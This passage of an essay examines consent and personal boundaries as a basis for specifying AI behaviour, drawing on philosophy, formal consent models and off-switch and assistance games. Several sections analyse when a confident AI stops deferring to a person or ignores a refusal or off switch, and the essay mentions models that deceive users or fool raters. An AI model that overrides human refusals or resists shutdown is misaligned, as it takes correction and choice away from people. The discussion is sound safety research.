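It is less clear how anyone would know that the list of goals was complete. Kolly and Segerie described a check in which language models look for extreme situations that satisfy every item on the list but leave people unhappy. One commenter on the bacterium post doubted that patching such gaps would be enough. In the commenter's example, someone hurts a man, Steve, by creating and mistreating minds he would care about without telling him, so nothing inside his boundary changes. Protecting the new minds' own boundaries would deal with that case, but the commenter's main point was that a clever AI system trying to hurt Steve will find gaps that human testers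 can't. That seems right, and it counts against any human-written list if the system is looking for ways around it.

Davidad said that boundaries need additional criteria to cover psychological harm. To address superhuman persuasion, he suggested stopping autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. He also suggested the writer Mariven's criterion for deception, which requires treating mental states as beliefs about the world. Davidad conceded that this is not completely accurate as science.

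Researchers have proposed several definitions of deception that could fill this role. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) defines it formally within structural causal games, which are models of how agents' decisions affect one another. Thormann (2026) quotes a definition by Tarsney, under which a statement is deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about a question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". This improves on the prediction-error test because it would cover a false advert for a baldness cure even if people had seen thousands like it. It would still not cover a truthful casino advert shown to a gambling addict on payday. It also depends on what the listener would endorse, which is the kind of fact about a person's mind that boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

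### Davidad's views in 2025 and 2026

Davidad does not seem to have withdrawn the test or revised his verdicts, but he now has less reason to rely on the test. In 2024 he wanted bright lines partly because he distrusted informal judgment. By 2026 he had much more confidence in the judgment of AI systems. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a debate with Alfour, Davidad claimed that frontier language models have grasped what it means to be good, which he thinks makes alignment much easier than he had expected. He granted that the models don't reliably act on this understanding and still often try to deceive their users.

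Davidad has also become less attached to sharp divisions between people. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a discussion with Vals, he called the idea of individuals who don't overlap an "important approximation", but said that value and meaning come from the overlap. A boundary test can work with an approximation, but an approximation is a less secure basis for the test than the natural boundaries he had hoped to find in the world.

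Despite his optimism, he told Vals that he still considered a 5–8% risk unacceptable. In January 2026, Mint's *'We will be outcompeted'* reported his warning that nobody can assume advanced AI systems are reliable. He remains a technical advisor to Ammann's programme, which now applies its mathematical tools to cybersecurity.

In the conversation with Alfour, Davidad thought it moderately likely that a superintelligence with good values would agree to change only a few things in the world at a time, to preserve "informed consent". The prediction-error test can't enforce such consent, because a long series of small changes may pass whether or not anyone has agreed to them.

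## Consent as a permission that a person grants

A patient who tells a surgeon to go ahead releases the surgeon from a duty not to cut her, which is called a waiver. If consent is a waiver, a boundary specification should check whether the patient has granted a permission that covers the incision, instead of measuring how surprising the incision is. This check would also handle the patient who forgot signing the form, because forgetting a permission doesn't withdraw it.

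### Why not pay people afterwards?

Davidad has acknowledged that his "night watchman" descends from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of boundaries and consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) described a line around each person that encloses an area in "moral space". In the tradition of John Locke, a person's rights determine where the line runs, so it needn't follow the skin or any other physical layer. Nozick wrote that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings."

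He then asked why anyone should need consent in advance. A society could let people cross each other's boundaries as long as they paid full compensation, meaning enough to leave the other person no worse off than if the crossing had not happened.

Nozick's first objection is that compensating people afterwards gives the whole benefit to one side. Suppose a company would pay up to $500 to run a cable under your lawn, and you would accept $100 or more. If the company has to ask first, the price could be anywhere between the two. If it may dig first and compensate you later, it owes you $100 and keeps the whole $400 gain. Nozick saw no reason why one side should always get everything. A law could require the company to pay whatever price the two of you would have agreed on, but he thought the best way to discover that price was to let the two sides negotiate.

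Nozick also argued that permitting compensated assaults would make people afraid. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger told the same person that he might break their arm in the next month, and would pay them $2,000 if he did, they would spend a miserable month. Everyone would live with this fear, but attackers would compensate only the people they attacked. Nozick accepted that some crossings aren't frightening. Few people would be frightened to hear that someone might take their car for a while and pay in full. He added more briefly that the rule would use people as means and upset their plans arbitrarily, and that no payment can make up for some injuries.

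Capable AI systems would weaken some of Nozick's arguments for requiring consent more than others. A system that could predict how a negotiation would end could pay the right price without negotiating, which removes much of the objection that compensation without consent may be unfair. People would still fear having their boundaries crossed, and would presumably fear it more if nobody could resist the system. But Nozick conceded that fear would not be a very deep reason for a prohibition if people who grew up among random assaults learned to tolerate them. His objection to using people as means doesn't depend on fear or on whether prices can be predicted, so it probably matters most for an AI specification, though he gave it only part of a sentence.

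Nozick didn't want to prohibit every boundary crossing that lacked prior consent. Punishing accidents would make everyone insecure, and asking the person beforehand is sometimes impossible or extremely difficult, as in his example of someone spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. He thought it could be acceptable to act without consent and compensate the person later if the act wasn't of a kind that people fear and did enough good, but he admitted that he had no precise principle. The exception doesn't apply when the person has said no. It also covers fewer cases as asking gets easier, and an AI system can send a message in a second.

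Nozick had more trouble with risk. A delivery robot on a pavement slightly endangers everyone it passes, and it can't ask them all for permission. Counting every tiny risk as a violation would ban the robot, along with trains and mines, but Nozick found no principled way to set a threshold for acceptable risk within a theory of natural rights. A specification based on permissions has the same problem and would need a separate rule for risks to bystanders.

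### Is consent a state of mind or a message?

Consent is a little strange because it lets a person remove someone else's duty just by deciding to. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) compares this power, which creates rights for others, with promising, which creates obligations for ourselves. Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, agreed in a reply with the same title that consent changes what other people may do.

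Hurd holds that consent requires a particular mental state but no outward sign, though the state lacks moral force if it results from duress, insanity or youth. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, also places consent in the mind and identifies it with waiving one's objection to an act. On this view, a signature is only evidence of consent. It affects how much we should blame someone who relied on it, but not whether the consent existed.

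Other philosophers think consent is more like a promise, which you can't make without telling anyone. Some hold that the right kind of sign is enough by itself, while hybrid theorists require both the sign and the attitude behind it. The three positions differ on an invented case in which a delivery robot comes through Maya's garden gate three days in a row, and each tap on "allow" in her app lasts only until midnight.

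| What happens | Mental theory | Sign alone is enough | Hybrid theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: Maya taps "allow" by mistake and doesn't want the robot in her garden | No consent | Consent | No consent |
| Tuesday: she is happy for it to come in but gives no sign | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Wednesday: she is happy for it to come in and taps "allow" | Consent | Consent | Consent |

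One disputed case in the published debate involves a go-between. Jane wants Jim to come to her pool party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken instead tells Jim that he isn't welcome, but Jim comes anyway. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) used the case in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* against Tom Dougherty, who had argued that consent needs outward expression. In *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, Dougherty (2019) replied that the case is not a counterexample to his theory. He requires public behaviour for all consent, but communication only when the stakes are high, and Jane behaved publicly when she spoke to Ken. He also doubted that more cases would settle the matter, since philosophers have opposite intuitions even about the same case. An AI system in Jim's position should stay away whoever is right about Jane, because it has received a refusal from the host's messenger.

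Alexander and colleagues raised a more serious objection about sexual consent. They argued that if consent requires communication, someone who correctly believes that the other person is willing, but has had no sign of it, is as culpable as someone who carries on knowing that the other person is unwilling. Dougherty answered that both act impermissibly but the second does something far worse. A specification could reflect this difference by penalizing a wanted crossing without permission less than a crossing against the person's will. The smaller penalty would still have to be large enough that an AI never does better by guessing than by asking.

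### Why others need a public sign

The best argument for requiring a sign is based on the other party's position. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, imagines a world without consent, where surgery is permissible if the patient stably and autonomously wants it. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that would probably improve his life but isn't strictly necessary. Beth can't be sure that he is sincere, or that he won't discover partway through that he didn't want it. If she operates and he turns out not to have wanted it, she will have seriously wronged him and may owe him compensation. She might reasonably refuse, which would leave Arnold without a surgeon.

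Consent ought to solve this by letting Arnold take on the risk himself. But if consent depends on a hidden state of mind, Beth again risks wronging him, because Arnold could sign the form without being in that state. The mental theorists can reply that nobody would blame her, but Beth wanted to avoid wronging Arnold, and being blameless doesn't guarantee that. Bolinger concludes that a clear sign must ordinarily be enough for consent. If you tell your flatmate to feel free to borrow your car for the weekend, you can't complain when you find it gone, even if you spoke without thinking.

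She restricts which signs count as consent. It must be public knowledge that the behaviour signals consent, and people who don't want to consent must be able to avoid it without undue hardship. The person relying on the sign must not have good evidence that it is misleading, and must look for a stronger sign when a mistake would be serious and would mostly hurt the other party. A careless remark can therefore be enough to lend someone a car, but not to authorise an operation. Signs given under threat fail two of these conditions, because the victim can't withhold the sign without risking serious harm and the person making the threat knows that the threat produced it.

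By this standard, Maya's mistaken tap on Monday gives the robot permission if the button is clear and easy to avoid, but not if people keep hitting it by accident. The standard suits a specification because a developer can test the button without knowing what Maya was thinking. Bolinger leaves open whether consent can also exist without any sign, so she doesn't rule out that Tuesday's crossing was permissible. But the robot had no way to know on Tuesday whether Maya consented, and asking her would have taken little effort. A specification can require a sign without settling what consent is.

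### Criteria for software agents

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh (2022) brought this debate to software. He complained that AI systems applied consent without being able to represent it or reason about it. In his example, an agent acting for a user called Alice plans to post a picture of her with her friends. The picture affects the friends' privacy too, so the agent needs their consent as well as hers. Singh listed nine criteria for valid consent and sorted them by three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication.

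| Standard | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Objective | Others can observe the consent; nobody coerces the consenter |
| Subjective | The consenter is mentally fit, has the right beliefs and intentions, pays attention, and knows the relevant facts |
| Practical | The consenter meets legal conditions such as age; the other party neither dominates nor misleads them |

Singh requires consent to meet two standards, one for the outward sign and one for the state of mind. Maya's tap on Monday meets the first, visibility, but not the second, intention. This is a sensible way to combine the theories, but a machine could log a tap or look up a date of birth much more easily than it could tell whether Maya was paying attention or believed something false.

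Later work has concentrated on the parts that software can record. Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, represent a consent as a list of five items,

⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩,

where G gives consent, R receives it, N is the set of norms they have agreed on, g is the receiver's stated goal and t is the action. The norms normally include an authorisation and a commitment by the receiver to achieve the goal. The authorisation applies only while a condition c is true:

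c = c_det ∧ ¬c_exp.

The authorisation is in force when the event that starts it has happened and the event that ends it has not. If the parties change the action, the goal or the norms, they need new consent. Consent does not lapse merely because time passes, so a parent who lets a child take the car and then falls asleep is still consenting.

A consent begins in negotiation, where it either fails or becomes active. An active consent ends when the parties honour it, someone violates it, it expires unused, or someone withdraws. It counts as honoured only if the receiver achieves the stated goal and keeps to the rules, so the wording of the goal matters. A surgeon can promise to "remove the tumour", but if the stated goal is "cure the cancer", the surgeon might do everything right and still break the commitment.

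Apeiron and colleagues call their view hybrid, but they treat the outward act as sufficient to change the norms, so Maya's mistaken tap would presumably take effect. A Utrecht master's thesis, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, has since tested their model in simulations where agents with three personas share resources. The thesis also explored whether language models can reason with their model.

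*Anumati* (2026), which proposes a formal consent model for autonomous agents, notes that an agent can evaluate every clause of a policy before each action and leave a trail that a regulator can inspect. Hardly anyone checks terms of use this thoroughly. So far, though, few developers commit their agents to respecting even a simple refusal. *Anumati* cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agents, only 6 of which had an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website bots should not visit. The survey found no clear statement at all for 16 of them.

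### A sample permission

A permission for Maya's robot might look like this. It covers a single delivery, since a permission that covers many actions raises further problems.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Grantor | Maya, who lives alone at the address and has the right to admit visitors |
| Grantee | One named robot, which her pharmacy operates |
| Action | Open the garden gate, go up the path and leave one parcel in the porch |
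| Purpose | Deliver the prescription Maya ordered yesterday |
| Limits | Path and porch only; cameras for navigation only |
| Expiry | 4 p.m. today, or when the robot has left the garden after the delivery, whichever comes first |
| Withdrawal | Maya can withdraw at any time, in the app or by telling the robot; the robot then leaves by the shortest route |

The specification would let the robot enter only if it has a current permission and its action fits every field of that permission.

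At 2.30 p.m. the robot opens the gate, puts the prescription in the porch and leaves. These actions match every field of the permission, so this is a welcome crossing.

On another visit under the same terms, the robot pauses on the path and films the garden because the pharmacy wants better maps. This violates Maya's permission, because she allowed the cameras for navigation and the visit for a delivery. The robot is standing where she said it could, so its position alone would not reveal the violation. Purpose is perhaps the most useful field for an AI system, since many harmful uses of access look the same from outside as the use the person agreed to.

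In the third case, the robot is halfway up the path when Maya opens a window and tells it to go away. Continuing to the porch is now a violation, even though the robot has almost finished a delivery she ordered. But if withdrawing consent cancelled the whole permission at once, leaving would be a violation too, because the robot has to cross her garden to get out. The permission therefore needs a clause that still allows a safe exit after consent is withdrawn. Consent to surgery needs the same clause more urgently. A patient under local anaesthetic who says "stop" halfway through an operation has withdrawn consent to the rest of it, but presumably still wants the surgeon to close the wound.

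### Tokens that carry authority

The robot has to read the permission in the table and obey it, because nothing in the table physically stops the robot. Computer security has a stricter arrangement, the object-capability model, in which a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable token for that resource. Holding the token authorises the program to act. The security researcher Mark Miller has worked on this model. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* presents the model as an application of boundaries to computer systems, and compares permission to read with a person's unique ability to observe certain things, such as their own experience, and permission to write with their unique ability to control certain things, such as their own actions.

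The pharmacy's robot would receive a token that opens only the lock on Maya's gate, once, before 4 p.m. Without the token, the gate stays locked however the robot behaves. Programmers usually make such a token revocable by pointing it at an intermediary instead of the lock itself. Maya keeps control of the intermediary, and if she switches it off, the token stops working no matter who holds it. Using a token is a big improvement on trusting the robot to check a list, and it follows the security principle of giving each program only the access its task requires.

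Consent differs from an access token in several ways. The gate opens for anyone who presents the token, so a robot can give a second robot access by passing the token on, but Maya consented only to the first robot. The lock can't check a robot's purpose, so requiring a token wouldn't prevent the filming. Skin also has no lock. A hospital could build a surgical robot that won't start without a token, but it can't make the patient's skin block a blade when there is no token.

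Revocation also stops only future use. It doesn't remove a robot that is already in the garden or retrieve data that the robot has already sent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem in chains of AI agents, where one request can trigger a series of actions by other services and agents. After the user withdraws consent, an agent further down the chain may keep acting as if it still applied, and others may already have stored the data. A revocable token helps only if every agent in the chain has to present it each time, and revoking it can't erase data that a recipient has already read.

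### Valid-looking records without valid consent

The main objection is that an AI system could hold a perfect record of a consent that was never valid. Bolinger describes a mix-up in which a nurse hands a doctor a form with the patient's signature and says he saw her sign it, but the patient didn't sign and doesn't agree to the surgery. The doctor would be blameless in operating, but would still wrong the patient and owe her compensation. Bolinger thinks that public signs create permissions, but she holds that the patient has to make the sign, and the form is only evidence that she made it. Maya's robot is in the doctor's position every day, because it sees a database entry and never sees Maya tap the button.

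The record can also be accurate when the person doesn't know what they agreed to. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI systems for medical diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, points out that people sometimes use these systems directly by phone, with no built-in disclosure of what is analysing their data. A patient who doesn't know that an AI system is involved can't refuse it or ask for a human review. Singh similarly criticises websites that disclose their terms and ask for a click. People accept because the terms are complicated and non-negotiable, and their clicks show little about what they understood.

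A record may also leave out the alternatives. Hodges (2020), in *Consent and Concepts*, argues that people always consent to one thing as against others, even when nobody names the others. If a doctor offers an operation as the only alternative to no treatment, a patient who agrees to it hasn't agreed to have it instead of tablets that the doctor never mentioned. If this is right, the sample permission lacks a field for the alternatives. The omission hardly matters for a parcel, but a medical AI system should record which options it presented.

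Defenders of permissions can reply that the record is necessary but not sufficient. The robot stays out unless it has one, and even then it must stop if it has good evidence that something is wrong, such as a frightened voice or a signature from someone who was under anaesthetic at the time. Riskier actions call for more checking. Before an operation, for example, the system could ask the patient to explain in her own words what the surgeon is going to do.

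The reply needs two qualifications. A record can't be necessary in every case, because an unconscious patient can't create one. Deciding whether a record is good enough also takes the kind of informal judgment that Davidad distrusted. But the rule lets a system use that judgment only to veto a crossing that already has a record. A system with poor judgment might turn away parcels that people had ordered, or act on a forged form, but it could not authorise an operation that nobody had signed for.

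## Consent inferred from what a person would agree to

Hardly anyone thinks doctors wrong an unconscious patient by giving her a blood transfusion, even though she can't consent. The obvious explanation is that she would have agreed if she had been awake. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning consent that a person did not give but would have given under specified conditions. If hypothetical consent can justify a transfusion, it might justify much else, including letting an AI system sometimes act without asking when it can predict well what a person would agree to.

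The view is most convincing when asking is impossible, too slow or more trouble than the act itself. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) discusses the transfusion and a case in which a stranger is about to walk onto an unstable bridge. You share no language and the interpreter won't arrive in time, so you hold the stranger back. Dougherty suggested a less serious case to Enoch, in which you gently touch a sleeping train passenger at the last stop because you can't ask permission without waking them. AI systems may often be in the rescuer's position at the bridge, because they can act much faster than anyone can answer. A care robot that sees someone falling has a fraction of a second to catch them.

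### Prediction and idealisation

You can predict what someone would agree to if you asked them now, with their present beliefs and fears, or you can idealise and work out what they would agree to if they were fully informed and rational. The stranger at the bridge would tell you to let go if you asked now, and would agree to being held only after learning about the bridge.

The two conflict more sharply over a man who needs a transfusion but is terrified of needles. He would refuse it if asked, but would accept it if he were rational. Enoch compares him with a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds, and stipulates that she too would accept one if she were rational.

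| Patient | Would they agree if asked now? | Would they agree if rational? | Enoch's verdict on a transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | Yes | Yes | Permissible |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | No | Yes | Permissible |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | No | Yes | Unsure, but more troubling |
| Awake and refusing out of fear | No | Yes | Unsure |
| Awake Christian Scientist, refusing | No | Yes | Unsure, but more troubling than fear |

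Neither method matches these verdicts. Prediction can't distinguish between the two unconscious patients who would refuse, and idealisation treats all five patients as willing. Enoch explains the verdicts by saying that some desires are deeper than others. The man may see his fear as something foreign that he would like to be rid of, but the woman's religion is part of who she is, so overriding her refusal is an assault on her self in a way that overriding his is not.

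This seems right about the two patients, but it would be a dangerous test for an AI system. A system allowed to sort refusals into deep and superficial ones could override any refusal by calling it superficial. Enoch grants that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments, and an AI system that deals with millions of people is more like a state than a family doctor. Ammann's goal of specifications that publics "would endorse on reflection" is also an idealisation, so someone has to decide what reflection would change.

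Ordinary people seem to idealise less than philosophers do. The talk *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* drew on studies in which people counted consent as valid as long as the person had the capacity to decide autonomously, even if the decision itself was neither rational nor authentic. Those findings concern agreement, though, and people might judge an irrational refusal differently.

### Is a hypothetical contract a contract?

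The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday you find out it is valuable. A court can't fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday because you would have agreed to on Monday.

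Dworkin thought that when an imaginary agreement to a rule seems persuasive, we are actually persuaded by other reasons for the rule. In his example, poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short, and one of them proposes throwing the hand in because everyone would have accepted that rule before the game. The real argument is that the rule is fair and sensible, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing to it.

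He made an exception for a man whom a doctor finds unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have consented, he loses nothing by not being consulted, because his will favoured the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted. This suggests that an AI system could rely on what someone would say now, but not on what they would have said last week, before they learned something relevant.

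Enoch answers the poker argument with a comparison from science. A biologist can explain something by saying that a substance dissolves in water, regardless of which of several physical structures makes it soluble. Similarly, the unconscious patient might want to live because she fears death or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor's permission depends only on the fact that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

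Enoch argues that whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters. Hypothetical water can't replace actual water because people want water to quench their thirst. Actual consent protects two values of autonomy, which he calls nonalienation and sovereignty. Nonalienation means that a person's life follows their own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the last say over certain matters. Hypothetical consent can't serve sovereignty at all, but it can serve nonalienation, because treating an unconscious patient as she would have wanted keeps her life in line with what she cares about.

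Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. None of the father's deep commitments involve salt, but it is his dinner, and once he has insisted, the decision is his. Telling him that he would agree with her under better conditions would be irrelevant. For the same reason, Enoch holds that no hypothetical consent could make sex permissible after someone has refused.

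An example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, which Enoch discusses in a footnote, raises a sharper problem for AI systems. An absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. A system that predicts only whether she would say yes will take the book. It also needs to predict whether she wants to be asked, as she probably does for most of her belongings.

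### How an assistance game decides when to ask

Assistance games express this view as a mathematical model in which a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine starts by assigning probabilities to the person's possible goals and updates them as it watches the person act. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with the usual method of training AI assistants on human ratings, which can reward a model for fooling the raters and gives it little reason to ask what a user meant.

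*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such a machine would wait for permission. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human veto it. If the human always chooses correctly and asking has no drawbacks of its own, proposing is never worse than acting, because the veto blocks only actions that would have been bad for the human.

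Real questions take up people's time. Suppose a care robot could change a resident's dressing while he dozes, or wake him to ask. Let p be the robot's probability that he wants it done, L the loss if he doesn't, and c the cost of waking him. If changing the dressing looks better than leaving it alone, and his answer will be reliable, the robot does better by asking when

(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose L = 20 and c = 0.5. If the robot is 90 per cent sure he would agree, the expected loss from acting without asking is 2, which is more than c, so it should ask. At 98 per cent the expected loss is 0.4, which is less than c, so it should act without waking him. The benefit of the dressing doesn't affect the choice, because if he wants it, he gets it whether or not the robot asks.

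Recent systems make the same comparison in language. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked.

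This is good evidence that asking more questions doesn't always lead to better service. But the users were simulated, and even the best result left about two-fifths of the preferences unsatisfied, which would be a poor basis for touching anyone without asking.

The assistant also asked less often when users could easily correct it afterwards. That is sensible for a wrong answer to a factual question, but for boundaries it brings back the arrangement Nozick opposed, in which others act first and compensate the person later. The formula can account for this by assigning irreversible acts a large L, provided the system estimates L correctly.

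Laidlaw and colleagues developed an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. It can only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, so it can't ask questions and instead infers the plan from what its partner builds. In one case it made the walls too tall, saw the player break a single block, and then removed the other extra blocks itself. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. Acting without asking works well here because anyone can remove a block afterwards.

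### A better predictor asks less

As p approaches 1, the left side of the inequality approaches zero, and any downside to asking is enough to stop the system from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that the robot in their model loses its incentive to wait for the human as its uncertainty disappears.

Suppose that, for each of 1,000 dressings, the care robot is justifiably 98 per cent sure the resident would agree. It never asks, and about 20 of the dressings are against his wishes. By the robot's own measure this is the better policy, because those 20 carry a total penalty of 400 units, while waking him every time would have carried 500. A perfect predictor would make no mistakes, but the resident would still have had no say in any of the 1,000 decisions, and so would still have lost what the salt example describes.

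A confident machine may also disregard a refusal. In an assistance game, "no" is evidence about what the person wants, and its weight depends on how well the machine thinks the person chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reasonably say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But in their model, a robot that is certain of someone's preferences will defer only if that person is perfectly rational, and no adult is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot dealing with a fallible human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty may not be enough, though. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an uncertain AI might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring would teach it our actual preferences.

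Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a person can be unable to correct a robot that is only moderately confident in a wrong guess about their goal. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants both at the side, but the robot thinks they probably want one at the side and one on top. If the robot is more than two-thirds sure of this, it builds the wrong shape whichever move the person makes. If the person puts a block on top, the robot adds one at the side. If the person puts one at the side, which is consistent with both goals, the robot adds one on top. The person can redirect a robot that treats their move as a deliberate signal, whatever the robot believed at first, though the proof covers only a limited class of games and assumes very rational players.

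Sometimes a machine has a good reason not to defer, because it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user can only approve or veto. The wrong code would crash the older version, so a user who has that version would veto everything. If the assistant always waits for approval, the expected payoff is 1. If it runs code for the older version immediately and waits only with code for the newer one, the payoff rises to 1.75. Like the stranger at the bridge, the user refuses something they would accept if they knew more. But Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can tell the user everything it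 has observed, it can safely leave the decision to the user. So when there is time to explain, it is better to inform someone than to guess what they would say if informed.

Keeping an AI ignorant is not a promising way to preserve the person's power to refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and Garber and colleagues found cases in which a less informed AI defers less to the person.

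Designers could instead count being asked as a benefit in itself. If the resident values it at v, the robot should ask when

(1 − p) × L + v > c,

so even a perfect predictor keeps asking whenever v is greater than c. This would deal with the colleague and her book. Unfortunately, the machine has to estimate v as well, and it gets less evidence about the resident's wishes once it stops asking. It would also still be weighing his right to decide against the inconvenience of waking him, while Enoch's father doesn't think that his say over the salt depends on how much he enjoys having it.

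A stricter rule would let a prediction stand in for consent only when the person can't answer in time and waiting would seriously harm them. In every other case, the system could use its prediction to choose what to offer, but it would have to ask before crossing a boundary and accept a refusal even if it believed the refusal was mistaken. The rule would still permit giving the transfusion and catching someone who falls. But unless the resident had given permission in advance, the system would have to wake him for all 1,000 dressings, including the 980 he would have been happy to sleep through.

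## The view that consent alone is not enough

Some people hold that certain crossings stay forbidden, or need a further justification, even when the person has validly agreed. Most of the views so far would treat the matter as settled if, for example, the resident tells the care robot in advance that it may change his dressings while he sleeps. Lakin argued that consent is not always enough in the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. He wrote that a patient's consent removes any conflict between surgery and respect for boundaries, but that in many other cases, which he didn't specify, consent does not cancel a violation.

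### The case for letting consent decide

The opposing view is an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg stated in *Harm to Self* (1986) as "one cannot be wronged by that to which one consents". Feinberg was asking what the state may make a crime, and for this purpose he counted something as harm only if it both set back a person's interests and wronged them by violating their rights. A boxer who loses two teeth in a fight he agreed to has suffered a setback but has not been wronged, so on this view preventing the injury is no reason to ban the fight.

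Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, compared interference in someone's private affairs to trespass, or to one state's aggression against another. He was interpreting John Stuart Mill and admitted that he preferred this reading. If the comparison holds, the overzealous protector in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, which stops the surgeon's blade, itself violates the patient's boundary.

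The maxim also keeps a specification simple, because the system has to determine only whether the consent is valid, not whether crossing the boundary is wise.

### Agreements that destroy later choice

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill himself made an exception for contracts to sell oneself into slavery, defending the rule that they are void. He argued that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone both out of regard for their liberty and because a choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all his future liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. We can also presume that a worker who stays in a harsh job finds it bearable if he is free to leave, but we lose that evidence when someone is a slave and has to stay.

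The point about evidence also applies to AI. Suppose a brain implant made its owner obey the manufacturer and feel content to do so. Her contentment would not show that she had chosen well, because the implant produced it. A specification could therefore forbid any boundary crossing that destroys a person's power to refuse later ones, even if the person consents to it.

Feinberg's principle doesn't support this rule. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that the principle protects a person's freedom to give up future freedom, even personal sovereignty, and so gives the present self authority over the later one.

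Mill's exception is also hard to confine to slavery, because sterilisation permanently removes a choice too, and assisted dying removes all of them. Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery, but that the necessities of life limited them everywhere. A system could apply a rule like this with little moral judgement, but whoever wrote the rule would have to decide which losses of freedom are too great to allow.

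### Duties that survive a signature

A financial adviser usually knows more than the client and can profit from the client's mistakes. US law therefore makes investment advisers fiduciaries, who owe their clients care and loyalty. *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission, covers how far adviser and client can change these duties by agreement. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the two sides may shape the relationship if the adviser makes full and fair disclosure and the client gives informed consent. A client might agree that the adviser will look after only her pension. But she can't waive the duty altogether, so a clause stating that the adviser is not a fiduciary, or that she waives all conflicts of interest, is inconsistent with the law.

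This limit, unlike Mill's, restricts the stronger party and leaves the weaker one free. The client may still put her savings into a terrible investment, but the adviser may not steer her into it to earn a hidden commission.

A medical AI system under the same duties of loyalty and care would have to serve the patient even if she had accepted terms that let it favour its maker's devices. Loyalty is fairly easy to specify, because a designer can list the interests that the system must disclose and must not pursue at her expense. Care is much harder, since the system would have to judge whether an operation is good for her, a question that boundary specifications were supposed to avoid. Agency law puts similar duties on people who act for others, which makes it a natural model for AI agents.

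Under the SEC's draft, consent would have had no effect where the adviser could not fully and fairly disclose the material facts about a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel. The final version was less strict and stayed closer to existing law, although Mondaq's *Applying the SEC Investment Adviser Conduct Standards to Private Funds* notes that even full disclosure with consent has limits. If lawmakers extended the draft rule to everything an AI system might do, it would invalidate much consent, because developers often can't say what the system's effects will be.

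### Norms that belong to a setting

A patient expects her doctor to share her records with a specialist, but would be shocked if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) uses this example to explain contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. A norm specifies who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and under what conditions it may be shared.

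Nissenbaum doubts that better consent forms could replace such norms, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A privacy notice that describes every flow of data is too long to read or understand, while a short one leaves out details that matter, such as which business partners get the data.

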